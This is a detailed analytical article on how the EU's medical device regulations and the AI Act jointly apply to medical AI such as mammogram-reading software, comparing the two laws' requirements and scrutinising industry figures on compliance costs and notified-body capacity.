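# Criticism of Dual Regulation of Medical AI under the MDR, IVDR and AI Act

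## How two EU laws apply to one medical AI product

In the debate over medical AI in the EU, "dual regulation" means that a single product must satisfy two laws. One is a device law, either Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices (the MDR) or, for tests on samples such as blood, Regulation (EU) 2017/746 on in vitro diagnostics (the IVDR). The other is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

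Device law and the AI Act share a model of product regulation. Before selling a product, the manufacturer has to show that it meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment, and then put the CE mark on it. For riskier products, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, has to check the manufacturer's work.

Suppose a company sells software that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) from a screening unit. The software marks suspicious areas and scores each examination for the likelihood of cancer. A radiologist looks at the images and the marks and decides whether to call the woman back.

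### From Rule 11 to a notified body

The program is a medical device because its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis. The MDR has four main classes of device, I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk, and Rule 11 of Annex VIII sets the class for software. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

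Software that reads mammograms may raise a false alarm that sends a healthy woman for a biopsy, or miss a tumour that goes on growing until the next screening round. It seems to belong in class IIb under the MDR, though one could argue for class III, since a late diagnosis of breast cancer can be fatal. The choice makes no difference for the AI Act, because every device from class IIa upwards needs a notified body. That body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, examines the technical documentation and clinical evidence (for classes IIa and IIb, on a sample of devices), and issues the certificates needed to sell the product.

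### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

The AI Act's most demanding rules for products concern "high-risk AI systems". Regulated products enter that category through Article 6(1), which contains two conditions, and both must hold, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the AI Act, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product. ("Provider" is the AI Act's word for whoever places the system on the market, here the manufacturer.)
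2. That product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party, which for medical devices means a notified body.

The mammogram reader meets the first condition because it is a device in its own right. The company sells it separately, it has its own intended purpose, and the MDR covers it directly. The definition of a safety component matters only for AI inside a larger device, such as a program that sets the X-ray dose in a mammography machine. In 2026, Parliament and the Council narrowed that definition to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The change does not help the maker of the mammogram reader, because the reader is itself the device.

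Rule 11 settles the second condition, because the AI Act has no separate risk test for devices at this step and relies on the class that device law has already assigned. High-risk status under the AI Act does not in turn raise a device's class under the MDR or IVDR, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents all member states (MDCG, 2025).

Some medical AI falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. An app that predicts fertile days for a couple who want to conceive is normally in class I, the residual class of Rule 11. The manufacturer certifies it without a notified body, so it does not meet the second condition. The same is true of non-sterile class A products under the IVDR. Class A is the lowest IVDR class and covers mostly laboratory instruments and sample containers. One example is an analyser with built-in AI that checks whether a tube contains enough blood.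 A test that reports a result about the patient is nearly always in class B or above, where a notified body must be involved and the AI Act's high-risk rules therefore apply.

The high-risk classification in Article 6(1) of the AI Act has some odd results. A class I device with a measuring function needs a notified body only for that function, yet the MDCG counts it as meeting the conditions. Mammogram-reading software that a hospital builds and uses in-house under Article 5(5) of the MDR falls outside Article 6(1), while identical software sold by a company falls within it. The AI Act's bans on certain AI practices (Article 5) and its transparency duties (Article 50) can still apply to class I devices, because they do not depend on device class. Annex III of the AI Act separately lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

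### What the manufacturer must do under each law

Once the mammogram reader counts as high-risk, its manufacturer has duties under both laws. The table below is based on the articles of those laws and, for most rows, on the MDCG document.

| Subject | MDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Continuous process over the device's whole life, centred on the safety of patients and users (Article 10(2), Annex I) | Continuous process over the system's whole life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) |
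| Quality management | System in proportion to the risk class and type of device (Article 10(9)) | System with at least thirteen elements, in proportion to the provider's size (Article 17) |
| Data | Robust clinical data that represent the intended use; no article specifically on training data | Relevant, sufficiently representative data for training, validation and testing, with an examination for bias (Article 10) |
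| Clinical evidence | Clinical evaluation, if necessary with a new clinical investigation (Article 61, Annex XIV) | No clinical evaluation; appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Human oversight | No separate article; usability and instructions for use serve part of the purpose (Annex I) | Design that lets people understand, disregard, override or stop the system (Article 14) |
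| Logging | No general duty to record events automatically | Automatic event logs throughout the system's lifetime (Article 12) |
| Monitoring after sale | Surveillance plan, periodic safety reports, reports of serious incidents (Articles 83 to 87) | Monitoring plan and analysis of performance in use; reports of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) |

Under the MDR, the manufacturer already has systems for risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale, and it must extend them to meet the AI Act. The risk file for the mammogram reader will cover missed cancers. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, it must also cover risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination if the program performs worse for one ethnic group.

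Logging is closer to a new task, since the software must record events so that problems can be traced afterwards. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers an earlier stage of development than the MDR's rules on clinical data. Under the MDR, a notified body asks for evidence that the finished reader works in the women it is meant for. Article 10 also requires the manufacturer to account for the model's training images, including where they came from and whom they leave out. The two sets of requirements partly overlap. The MDCG treats age, ethnicity, location and medical condition as characteristics that the datasets should represent, and it links this to both clinical evaluation and bias control.

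The AI Act has no equivalent to the MDR's clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer could meet all of the Act's requirements without showing that its product helps to diagnose cancer.

### The provisions against double work

The EU legislators foresaw that manufacturers would face both laws and wrote several provisions that let them combine the work. The general provision, Article 8(2) of the AI Act, allows a manufacturer to include the testing, reporting and documentation that the Act requires in the files and procedures it already keeps under device law. Article 9(10) does the same for risk management and Article 17(3) for quality management, while Article 11(2) provides for a single set of technical documentation. The maker of the mammogram reader can therefore keep one technical file and one quality system, with added chapters on training data, logging and human oversight.

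Article 8(2) lets the manufacturer avoid writing the same thing twice, but it doesn't remove any requirement. MDCG strongly encourage manufacturers to use it and add that the device must still comply fully with both laws. The European Commission are more optimistic in their draft guidelines, which describe these provisions as a single compliance framework that avoids any possible duplication. This is true of paperwork that covers the same ground, but it can't be true of a duty that exists in only one of the laws. A large part of the dispute is whether such a duty counts as duplication at all.

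Article 43(3) of the AI Act combines the assessments, as Article 8(2) does the documents. The manufacturer follows the conformity assessment procedure of the MDR or IVDR, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it, so there is no second procedure. But the assessment becomes larger. In its 2026 wording, Article 43(3) also covers the quality management system under Article 17 and applies parts of Annex VII that give the notified body access to the training data where necessary and, as a last resort, to the trained model.

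A notified body for devices may carry out this wider assessment if the authorities checked, when notifying it under device law, that it meets certain AI Act conditions on independence and competence. Under the EU's amending regulation, it must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Notified bodies are already in short supply, so the deadline also matters to manufacturers.

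MDCG 2025-6, published in June 2025, explains how to put these provisions into practice. The MDCG wrote it jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Board, the corresponding group of member-state representatives under the AI Act, as a set of questions and answers for manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities. According to the guidance, the two laws apply simultaneously and complement each other, because device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI. The guidance also warns that "deployer" in the AI Act (a hospital, say) and "user" in device law (the radiologist) are different concepts, one of several differences between the laws' definitions. It is not legally binding and predates the 2026 amendment.

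That amendment provided for stronger tools, most of which do not exist yet. The Commission must publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027, and must ask the European standards organisations for standards that help manufacturers comply with both laws at once.

The new Article 2(13) goes further by allowing limits on specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where a product law such as the MDR already gives equivalent or higher protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases in delegated acts, which are secondary rules that Parliament or the Council can block. If it found the MDR's risk management equivalent to Article 9, for example, the maker of the mammogram reader could drop some or all of the duties in that article. Until such an act is in force, a manufacturer has to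 plan for all the duties.

### Section A, Section B and the date of application

All of this follows from where device law is listed in Annex I of the AI Act, which has two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, they apply only indirectly, when the EU writes corresponding requirements into the sector's own rules.

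Article 2(2) settles which parts of the AI Act still apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and the 2026 amendment changed the list:

- Article 6(1), the classification rule;
- Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other EU laws and also contain the transitional and review provisions;
- Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), but only in so far as the sector's law has taken up the high-risk requirements.

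The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still give the older, shorter list: Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112. If the MDR were in Section B, the maker of the mammogram reader would not have to apply Articles 9 to 15 directly, and would have to comply with their substance only once device law included it.

The MDR and IVDR remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, as points 11 and 12. In the Official Journal text of 24 July 2026, the European Union's amending regulation moves only machinery from Section A to Section B, and the amended list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* also shows the MDR and IVDR in Section A. Under the new Article 113, the high-risk requirements apply to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year after the AI Act was originally due to apply in full.

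A mammogram reader already on the market by then gets a grace period. Under Article 111(2), the manufacturer can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change significantly. This may not be long if the manufacturer regularly retrains the software. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the grace period ends no later than 2 August 2030.

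Manufacturers' associations, some notified bodies and some academics object to this arrangement. They argue that it duplicates work that device law already requires, leaves companies unsure which rule governs and delays new products. Doctors', hospital and consumer organisations, testing bodies and other academics defend it, arguing that the AI Act covers risks that device law misses. Both sides can cite the recitals of the 2026 amendment, where Parliament and the Council wrote that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", but also gave possible overlaps as a reason for moving machinery to Section B.

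## Where the legal requirements overlap, conflict and differ

Critics and defenders of dual regulation have compared the device regulations and the AI Act article by article, and their claims vary in accuracy. Manufacturers must meet many requirements twice, although some critics misdescribe how. Of the two conflicts critics cite most often, one is real and the other is mostly a matter of wording. The AI Act adds protections that device law lacks, but it protects rights less for medical devices than for some other high-risk AI.

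### Duties that appear in both laws

DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a paper from a trade association for the digital industries, makes the complaint in its broadest form. According to the paper, the maker of an AI-enabled device must run two conformity assessments on the same product, one under each law, and these "cannot be merged into one". This is legally wrong. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer follows only the device-law procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements, and the paper describes the article correctly a few pages later. The device industry's own association had already welcomed the prospect of a single declaration of conformity in MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024).

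DIGITALEUROPE argues that a manufacturer could still end up with two notified bodies if its usual one is not qualified to check AI. This would be due to notified bodies' limited capacity rather than to what the articles require.

DIGITALEUROPE's narrower complaint is stronger. The single procedure contains both sets of requirements in full, and when the paper came out in April 2026, the AI Act had no mechanism for removing overlapping requirements. Three months later, Parliament and the Council added one, Article 2(13). In recital 5 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they accept that product laws may sometimes provide the same protection as the AI Act or more. But no duty is removed until the Commission adopts the delegated acts.

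DIGITALEUROPE also warns that manufacturers who can now certify their own products will lose that option where AI standards are missing. This hardly matters for medical devices, because Article 6(1) covers only those that already need a notified body.

The requirements match most clearly on risk management, which is covered by Annex I of the MDR, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), and by Article 9 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both laws require the manufacturer to identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, and revise the estimates with information from the market. They also rank the remedies in the same order: safer design, then protective measures, then information and training.

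A company that does all this for the mammogram reader under the MDR has met most of the health and safety requirements in Article 9 of the AI Act. It still has to consider fundamental rights and any effects on children and other vulnerable groups, and test the software against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set in advance.

Quality management overlaps almost as much. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, find that both laws require design and change control, verification and validation, and control of suppliers and data. Both work in industry, Setty as a regulatory affairs manager at the device maker Hologic, and they call the two laws complementary. At a 2025 conference, however, Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who advises device companies, called the AI Act's quality system "completely different", as Al-Faruque reported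 in *Treat AI Act as part of EU 'regulatory lasagna' for devices* (2025). That overstates the difference, because device manufacturers already have procedures for most of the thirteen elements in Article 17, such as design control, testing, incident reporting and record-keeping. The main addition is data management, from acquisition and labelling to storage and retention.

Vollebregt's criticism of the technical documentation requirements is stronger. The manufacturer may keep a single file, but the two laws define their terms differently, so the file has to state repeatedly which law's definition applies. The AI Act lets small companies use a simplified form for the part of the file it requires, but not for the part required by device law. Notified bodies must accept this form. The 2026 amendment extended the option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small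 or medium-sized business.

Annex III of the MDR requires a surveillance plan for devices after sale. The plan must include a systematic process for collecting experience with the device, thresholds for reassessing benefits and risks, and methods for spotting a rise in incidents. The AI Act's monitoring system serves the same purpose, as the provider gathers experience from use and finds out whether the product needs correction. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the AI Act's plan, but Parliament and the Council withdrew that power in 2026. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so companies can extend the plan they already have.

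The requirements overlap least on incident reporting. Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits device manufacturers' reports under the Act to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, while they report deaths and injuries under the MDR or IVDR.

### Two tests for a retrained mammogram reader

Suppose the company retrains the mammogram reader on new images a year after certification. Each law has its own test for whether a notified body must review the update before it goes to hospitals.

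Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after the product has gone on sale or into use is a "substantial modification" if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

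A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. According to the law firm King & Spalding, changes that the manufacturer planned in advance do not count as substantial if it described them in the original technical documentation and the initial assessment covered them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must also describe these changes so that the hospital knows what to expect.

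MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) points out that neither the MDR nor the IVDR defines "significant change", and that manufacturers rely on MDCG guidance to decide when they must involve a notified body. The association wants the AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" to follow that guidance, and had already asked for alignment in 2024. The MDCG's guidance on device law and the AI Act still treats "substantial modification" as a concept of the AI Act alone, so manufacturers have to apply both tests.

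The table applies them to three possible updates. The answers under device law are tentative because they depend on the guidance and the details of the update.

| Update | Substantial modification under the AI Act? | Significant change under device law? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining by a method, and within performance limits, that the notified body assessed at the start | No | Possibly; the AI Act's exemption does not apply to this test |
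| Unplanned retraining on images from a new supplier, with the same detection rate overall but too few older women in the data | Probably, because it affects compliance with Article 10 | Possibly not, if safety and performance stay the same |
| New function that clears normal scans without a radiologist | Yes, unless the company planned it and the first assessment covered it | Almost certainly |

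The answers can differ because the AI Act's test covers all the high-risk requirements, including data governance and logging, which device law barely covers. The definition of "substantial modification" is also ambiguous. Any retraining on new images has some bearing on the data governance requirements in Article 10, so every unplanned retraining is substantial if "affected" covers every change to the training data, but few are if it covers only changes that might put the company in breach. Article 96(1)(c) requires the Commission to write guidelines on the concept, which could resolve the ambiguity.

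The AI Act also has its own "significant change" test, and a product already on the market before 2 August 2028 loses its grace period if it undergoes such a change. In recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, Parliament and the Council write that the grace period lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", and then that a significant change to the design ends it. The maker of older software that reads mammograms would have to work out whether retraining the model ends the grace period in any case, or only if it changes the design significantly.

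The definition of a substantial modification also matters to hospitals. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that makes one, perhaps by retraining an image-reading AI system on its own patients' images, becomes the provider and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

DIGITALEUROPE is therefore right that the two laws may treat the same update differently. A company can satisfy both by following whichever test is stricter, so the laws don't strictly contradict each other. But the company may then need a notified body for an update that one of the laws would have allowed without one. Some companies may respond by updating less often, which may not be good for patients.

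### Feasible risk reduction and clinical benefit

The other conflict is about how far a manufacturer must reduce risk. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the AI Act requires reduction "as far as technically feasible", while device law allows a risk that the clinical benefit justifies, and a manufacturer cannot do both. The two laws define risk in nearly the same way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Article 3(2) of the AI Act and Article 2(23) of the MDR), although the association presents the conflict as a clash between definitions.

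The rest of the argument depends on quoting only half of Article 9(5). The paragraph first requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be acceptable. Point 4 of the MDR's Annex I contains the same test in almost the same words. If the law accepts some residual risk, it can't also require the manufacturer to remove all of it. The phrase about technical feasibility applies to the search for a safer design, where the MDR uses a similar phrase, "as far as possible".

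The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which point 2 of Annex I limits to reductions that do not harm the benefit-risk ratio. Recital 13 of the IVDR adds that manufacturers should take account of the state of the art in medicine. Article 9 of the AI Act has no equivalent explanation. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention benefit. Chakraborty and Setty, who otherwise stress how well the two laws fit together, also read "technically feasible" as going beyond the usual criteria for devices.

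This will rarely matter for the mammogram reader. It is technically feasible for the company to get rid of nearly all false alarms by having the software mark only the most obvious tumours, but doing so would be absurd. The AI Act does not require it, because a missed cancer is also a risk, Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance between measures, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy.

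If the software performed less well on dense breast tissue, in which tumours are harder to see, the company could make it refuse those images. This would protect women with dense breasts from the software's errors, but they would also lose the benefit of the extra cancers it finds. Under the MDR, the company can defend reading the images by arguing that refusing them would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Under the AI Act, it has to use the same argument to show that the residual risk is "acceptable". A notified body would probably agree, since Article 8(1) requires providers to take the intended purpose into account, but Article 9 does not guarantee that outcome.

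The difference in (b) is mostly one of wording, and a sentence in a standard or in the Commission's guidelines could probably close the small gap that remains. The question of fundamental rights is harder to resolve. A clinical benefit for most patients can justify some risk to health, but it is much less clear whether that benefit can justify worse treatment of one ethnic group, and neither law sets out how to weigh one against the other.

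### What only the AI Act requires

Flora Giorgio, a European Commission official, has said that the MDR does not cover human oversight, data integrity or bias. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a March 2026 brief to members of the European Parliament by the academics Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu, similarly argues that device law is about safety and performance and does not fully address biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal outcomes between patient groups.

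MedTech Europe had set out the industry's position earlier the same month. It argues that manufacturers already have comprehensive risk-management duties for the whole life of a device, along with an established standard, ISO 14971. It therefore wants compliance with those duties to count, where appropriate, as compliance with the matching duties in the AI Act.

The MDR covers bias only where it harms patients. If the mammogram reader misses more cancers in women of one ethnic group, that is a foreseeable hazard under Annex I of the MDR, and the manufacturer has to deal with it. Giorgio's statement is therefore too broad if it means that device law ignores bias altogether. But the manufacturer may not find that harm without looking for it, and Article 10 of the AI Act requires it to look. The company must account for the origin of its images, how people labelled them and what assumptions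 it made, and it must examine the data for bias.

Chakraborty and Setty give the example of an algorithm that detects skin cancer less well in darker skin because its training data were unrepresentative. A clinical study with few dark-skinned patients could easily miss this, but a check of the training data should reveal it.

The AI Act also gives the company a legal basis for the search. To test for ethnic bias, it needs data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a lets providers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions. MedTech Europe strongly supports the idea but objects to some of the conditions. One bars other parties from accessing the data, and the association wants companies to be able to use outside processors.

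The gap on human oversight is narrower than Giorgio's statement suggests. Point 5 of the MDR's Annex I already requires manufacturers to reduce use errors and to consider users' knowledge and training. Article 14 of the AI Act also specifically addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A radiologist with hundreds of scans to read may stop looking carefully at areas the software left unmarked. The company must supply the software in a form that keeps radiologists aware of this tendency and lets them override the result.

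Automatic logging has no real counterpart in the MDR, as Chakraborty and Setty also find. The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Breast screening seems to call for a much longer period, since a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening round.

The duties of deployers are the clearest addition. Van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu point out that many risks arise only when clinicians use a device, whereas the MDR and IVDR deal mainly with manufacturers and place no comparable duties on hospitals. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a hospital with the mammogram reader must:

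- follow the instructions for use and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that the images it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the software, and stop using it and alert the manufacturer and the authorities if it may present a risk;
- tell affected staff and their representatives before introducing it.

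None of this duplicates the manufacturer's work under device law. The Commission cannot remove it through delegated acts under Article 2(13), because the list of duties there stops at Article 25. However, the 2026 amendment weakened the wider duty to train staff. Article 4 now requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

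The three academics also credit the AI Act with a broader fundamental rights perspective, though that perspective is fairly narrow for medical devices. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Both duties apply only to the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage, so neither applies to a hospital that buys the mammogram reader.

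Article 9(3) also limits the manufacturer's duty to risks that better design or technical information can reduce. The manufacturer must deal with software that works less well for some women, but not with a health service that offers AI-assisted screening only in its richer districts.

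## What the figures on cost and certification capacity show

Nobody yet knows what it will cost a medical device manufacturer to comply with both laws, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to devices until August 2028. Every cost figure in the debate is therefore a forecast or a comparison with an earlier law. Most come from organisations with money at stake, since manufacturers would save money if the EU relaxed the requirements and notified bodies earn fees from assessments.

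### What one small company would pay

In its April 2026 Q&A, DIGITALEUROPE put the initial cost for a company with 50 employees at nearly €600,000, followed by €150,000 a year, and wrote that the numbers were based on "Commission methodology". But it credited the €600,000 to *European AI Standards* by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) in two other publications: the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter of 12 March that MedTech Europe also signed, and *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release of 7 May. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations in many industries.

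DIGITALEUROPE seems to have added up the total itself. The association's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), lists the parts in a footnote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

| Part of the €600,000 | Closest match in the interviews |
|---|---|
| €300,000 for annual operations | Top of the range of €200,000 to €300,000 a year that legal technology companies gave |
| €200,000 for certification | One medical technology company's estimate of more than €200,000 |
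| €100,000 for personnel | Expected yearly cost of dedicated compliance staff |

The sum combines answers from different companies in different industries, and two of its parts are yearly costs rather than initial ones. It may also count staff costs twice, since the legal technology companies' annual costs presumably include salaries. In their own summary, Kilian and colleagues give €100,000 to €300,000 a year. Their interviewees were also predicting costs under standards that did not exist yet. Kilian has interests on both sides, since he runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

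In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated costs for a company with 50 employees. They did this for the Commission before it proposed the AI Act. If the company had no quality management system, it would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set one up and bring one product to market. That includes €71,400 for upkeep, which recurs every year. DIGITALEUROPE's letter quotes the €319,000 correctly, but it also attributes a figure of up to €150,000 a year to the Commission's analysis. That is more than twice the study's figure for upkeep, and the letter does not explain the difference.

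The €319,000 figure is based mainly on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at the device maker Philips. His estimates were for a company with 100 employees launching a single medical device under the MDR. Renda and colleagues assumed that certifying AI would cost about the same, and scaled the numbers down for smaller companies by treating half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed. At a workshop, six of 11 respondents considered Cobbaert's estimates the most realistic.

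So the €319,000 is largely the cost of entering the medical device market from scratch. The maker of the mammogram reader has already paid much of this, because the MDR requires a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called it "misleading" to count the cost of such a system, since most companies that make AI already have one.

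For a company with 50 employees that only has to upgrade its system, the study estimates a first-year cost of €159,000 to €202,000. This includes €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the system, although Renda and colleagues write elsewhere in the study that this cost can't be distinguished from business as usual for such companies. Without it, the range falls to about €97,000 to €140,000. If the company also has an audited information security system, which the study treats as best practice for devices, the range falls further, to about €50,000 to €93,000.

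These sums cover quality management and certification, but not the work of meeting the requirements themselves, such as checking training data and designing for human oversight. Renda and colleagues estimate that this work costs €29,277 for an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17%. They assume a wage of €32 an hour, which most experts at the workshop thought too low. A mammogram reader probably costs far more than €170,000 to develop. If compliance costs rose in proportion to development costs, as Renda and colleagues assume when they scale their estimate up to the whole market, the work would cost about €290,000 for a reader that cost €1.7 million to develop.

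The study's method therefore supports estimates from roughly €80,000 to nearly €500,000 for an established device maker. The study does not price external legal advice or sales lost while waiting for a certificate, which would add to the total. Any savings from merging the AI assessment with an existing one also "remain unknown", according to the study, although that figure is the most important one for a dispute about duplication.

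DIGITALEUROPE has nevertheless treated the whole amount as duplication. In May, it announced that moving machinery to Section B would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. A month earlier, it had insisted that the move would keep all the high-risk obligations. If the obligations remain, most of the cost of meeting them also remains, and a company saves only on the work it would otherwise do twice.

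### Where the €31 billion comes from

DIGITALEUROPE also puts the burden of the dual system at €31 billion over five years, "covering 2.2 million European manufacturers". This figure probably comes from a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, since the amount and period match and DIGITALEUROPE cites the same think tank's paper for another number.

The think tank had started from the Commission's figures. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study for the Commission, replied that the think tank had probably multiplied the 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment in the EU. The study's figures support this explanation, since its upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion if the law applies in full to every AI system. But the main costs fall only on high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total.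 On that assumption, the upper estimates add up to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessment.

The assumption that 10% of AI counts as high-risk is a guess, and it is too low for medical AI, much of which needs assessment by a notified body. The study's upper estimates for the human health sector are about €1.6 billion over the five years if all AI counts as high-risk, and about €160 million if 10% does. Even these figures are a poor guide to what device makers would pay, because the study allocates costs to the sector that uses the AI, and so includes hospitals' administrative software.

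DIGITALEUROPE's two figures are also hard to reconcile. €31 billion spread over 2.2 million manufacturers is about €14,000 each. Yet a single company at the quoted rates would pay €600,000 at first and €150,000 in each of the next four years, or €1.2 million over five years. At that rate, €31 billion would cover about 26,000 companies, or 1.2% of all manufacturers. Both figures could be right if only that share made high-risk AI and no other industry paid anything, but the €31 billion comes from a calculation for the whole economy, including hotels, banks and schools. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the number of medical device manufacturers in Europe at 38,000 but does not estimate how many of them make AI.

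A third figure, €3.3 billion a year, is lower but also wrong. DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) cites the 2021 study for it and presents it as the annual cost of the AI Act if 10% of AI products are subject to it. In that study, €3.3 billion is the estimate for the whole world in 2025, and the corresponding estimate for the EU is €726 million. Bonefeld-Dahl repeated the figure in March 2026 as what it "costs" to comply, more than two years before the requirements apply to devices.

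### Delayed and abandoned products

DIGITALEUROPE uses the EU's move from the old device directives to the MDR and IVDR to show what could happen to medical AI. It writes that costs rose by 260% and that certification times doubled from 9–12 months to 12–24 months. It gives no source for either claim, and by its own figures only the upper end of the range doubled.

Even if the numbers are right, they do not predict the effect of the AI Act. Under the MDR, manufacturers needed new certificates for devices they were already selling, and Rule 11 moved almost all medical software into classes that require a notified body. Many software companies had to certify a quality management system for the first time. The AI Act, by contrast, adds requirements to an existing procedure, applies only to devices that contain AI, and gives older products a grace period.

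The comparison is more useful for certification capacity. The MDR required notified bodies to obtain new designations before they could certify under it, and the AI Act requires another. According to BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German device industry's association, the EU had to extend the MDR's deadlines several times. That is a good reason to expect delays in 2028, but it can't be used to calculate how long they will last.

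There is little direct evidence that the AI Act is keeping medical products off the market. DIGITALEUROPE surveyed 109 of its members in October 2024, and they reported that compliance costs had risen by 13% in five years, but the question covered all regulation in all industries. The association's example of an abandoned project is a factory camera meant to distinguish people from animals, so that animals would no longer halt production at night. Its healthcare example, a program that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, faced obstacles under data protection law, and DIGITALEUROPE writes that the program is not classed as high-risk under the AI Act.

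Healthcare AI companies told Kilian and colleagues in interviews that discrepancies between regulatory frameworks already delay their entry into the EU market and make the United States more attractive for a first launch. This supports the critics, but the companies were describing the system before the AI Act's high-risk requirements applied, so the existing rules must account for much of the delay. The interviews also suggest that companies used to the MDR are better prepared than those in unregulated industries. One healthcare company expected a fairly easy transition because it already had the necessary data governance, while start-ups and smaller medical technology companies still lacked the staff.

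### How many notified bodies will assess AI

Every high-risk medical device needs a notified body that can assess AI, so capacity may matter more to manufacturers than fees. The best-known figure comes from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, which found that only 20 of its 44 members were interested in designation under the AI Act. Cobbaert relays this finding in RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025), a report on a conference panel. He expected the field to consolidate and worried about manufacturers who wanted to stay with their current notified body.

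DIGITALEUROPE presents this as 20 of 44 medical device notified bodies, but 44 is the number of Team-NB's members. BVMed counted 51 bodies designated under the MDR in October 2025. If all of Team-NB's members are among them, between 39% and 53% of the 51 would apply, depending on how many of the other seven do.

The number of notified bodies is also a poor measure of capacity, because a large body can handle many more files than a small one. Two large bodies, BSI and TÜV SÜD, told the conference that they were preparing for AI Act assessments. If the 20 willing bodies include most of the large ones, they may already certify most medical software, and the shortage will be smaller than it appears from the count. Manufacturers whose notified body drops out would still have to find another.

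The figure of 20 also reflects what notified bodies intended in 2025, before Parliament and the Council set the January 2028 deadline for applying. Some that were not interested then may still apply to keep their customers, and others may stop certifying AI devices.

In an April 2025 position paper quoted by DIGITALEUROPE, Team-NB warned that delays would probably cause a shortage of designated bodies. It also warned that the market for medical device software could face major disruption, depending on how the authorities interpreted the AI Act's scope. Team-NB's members have an interest in the warning because they would benefit from a quicker designation procedure. But they would also earn more from a system with more assessments, so the warning is harder to dismiss as an excuse to avoid the work.

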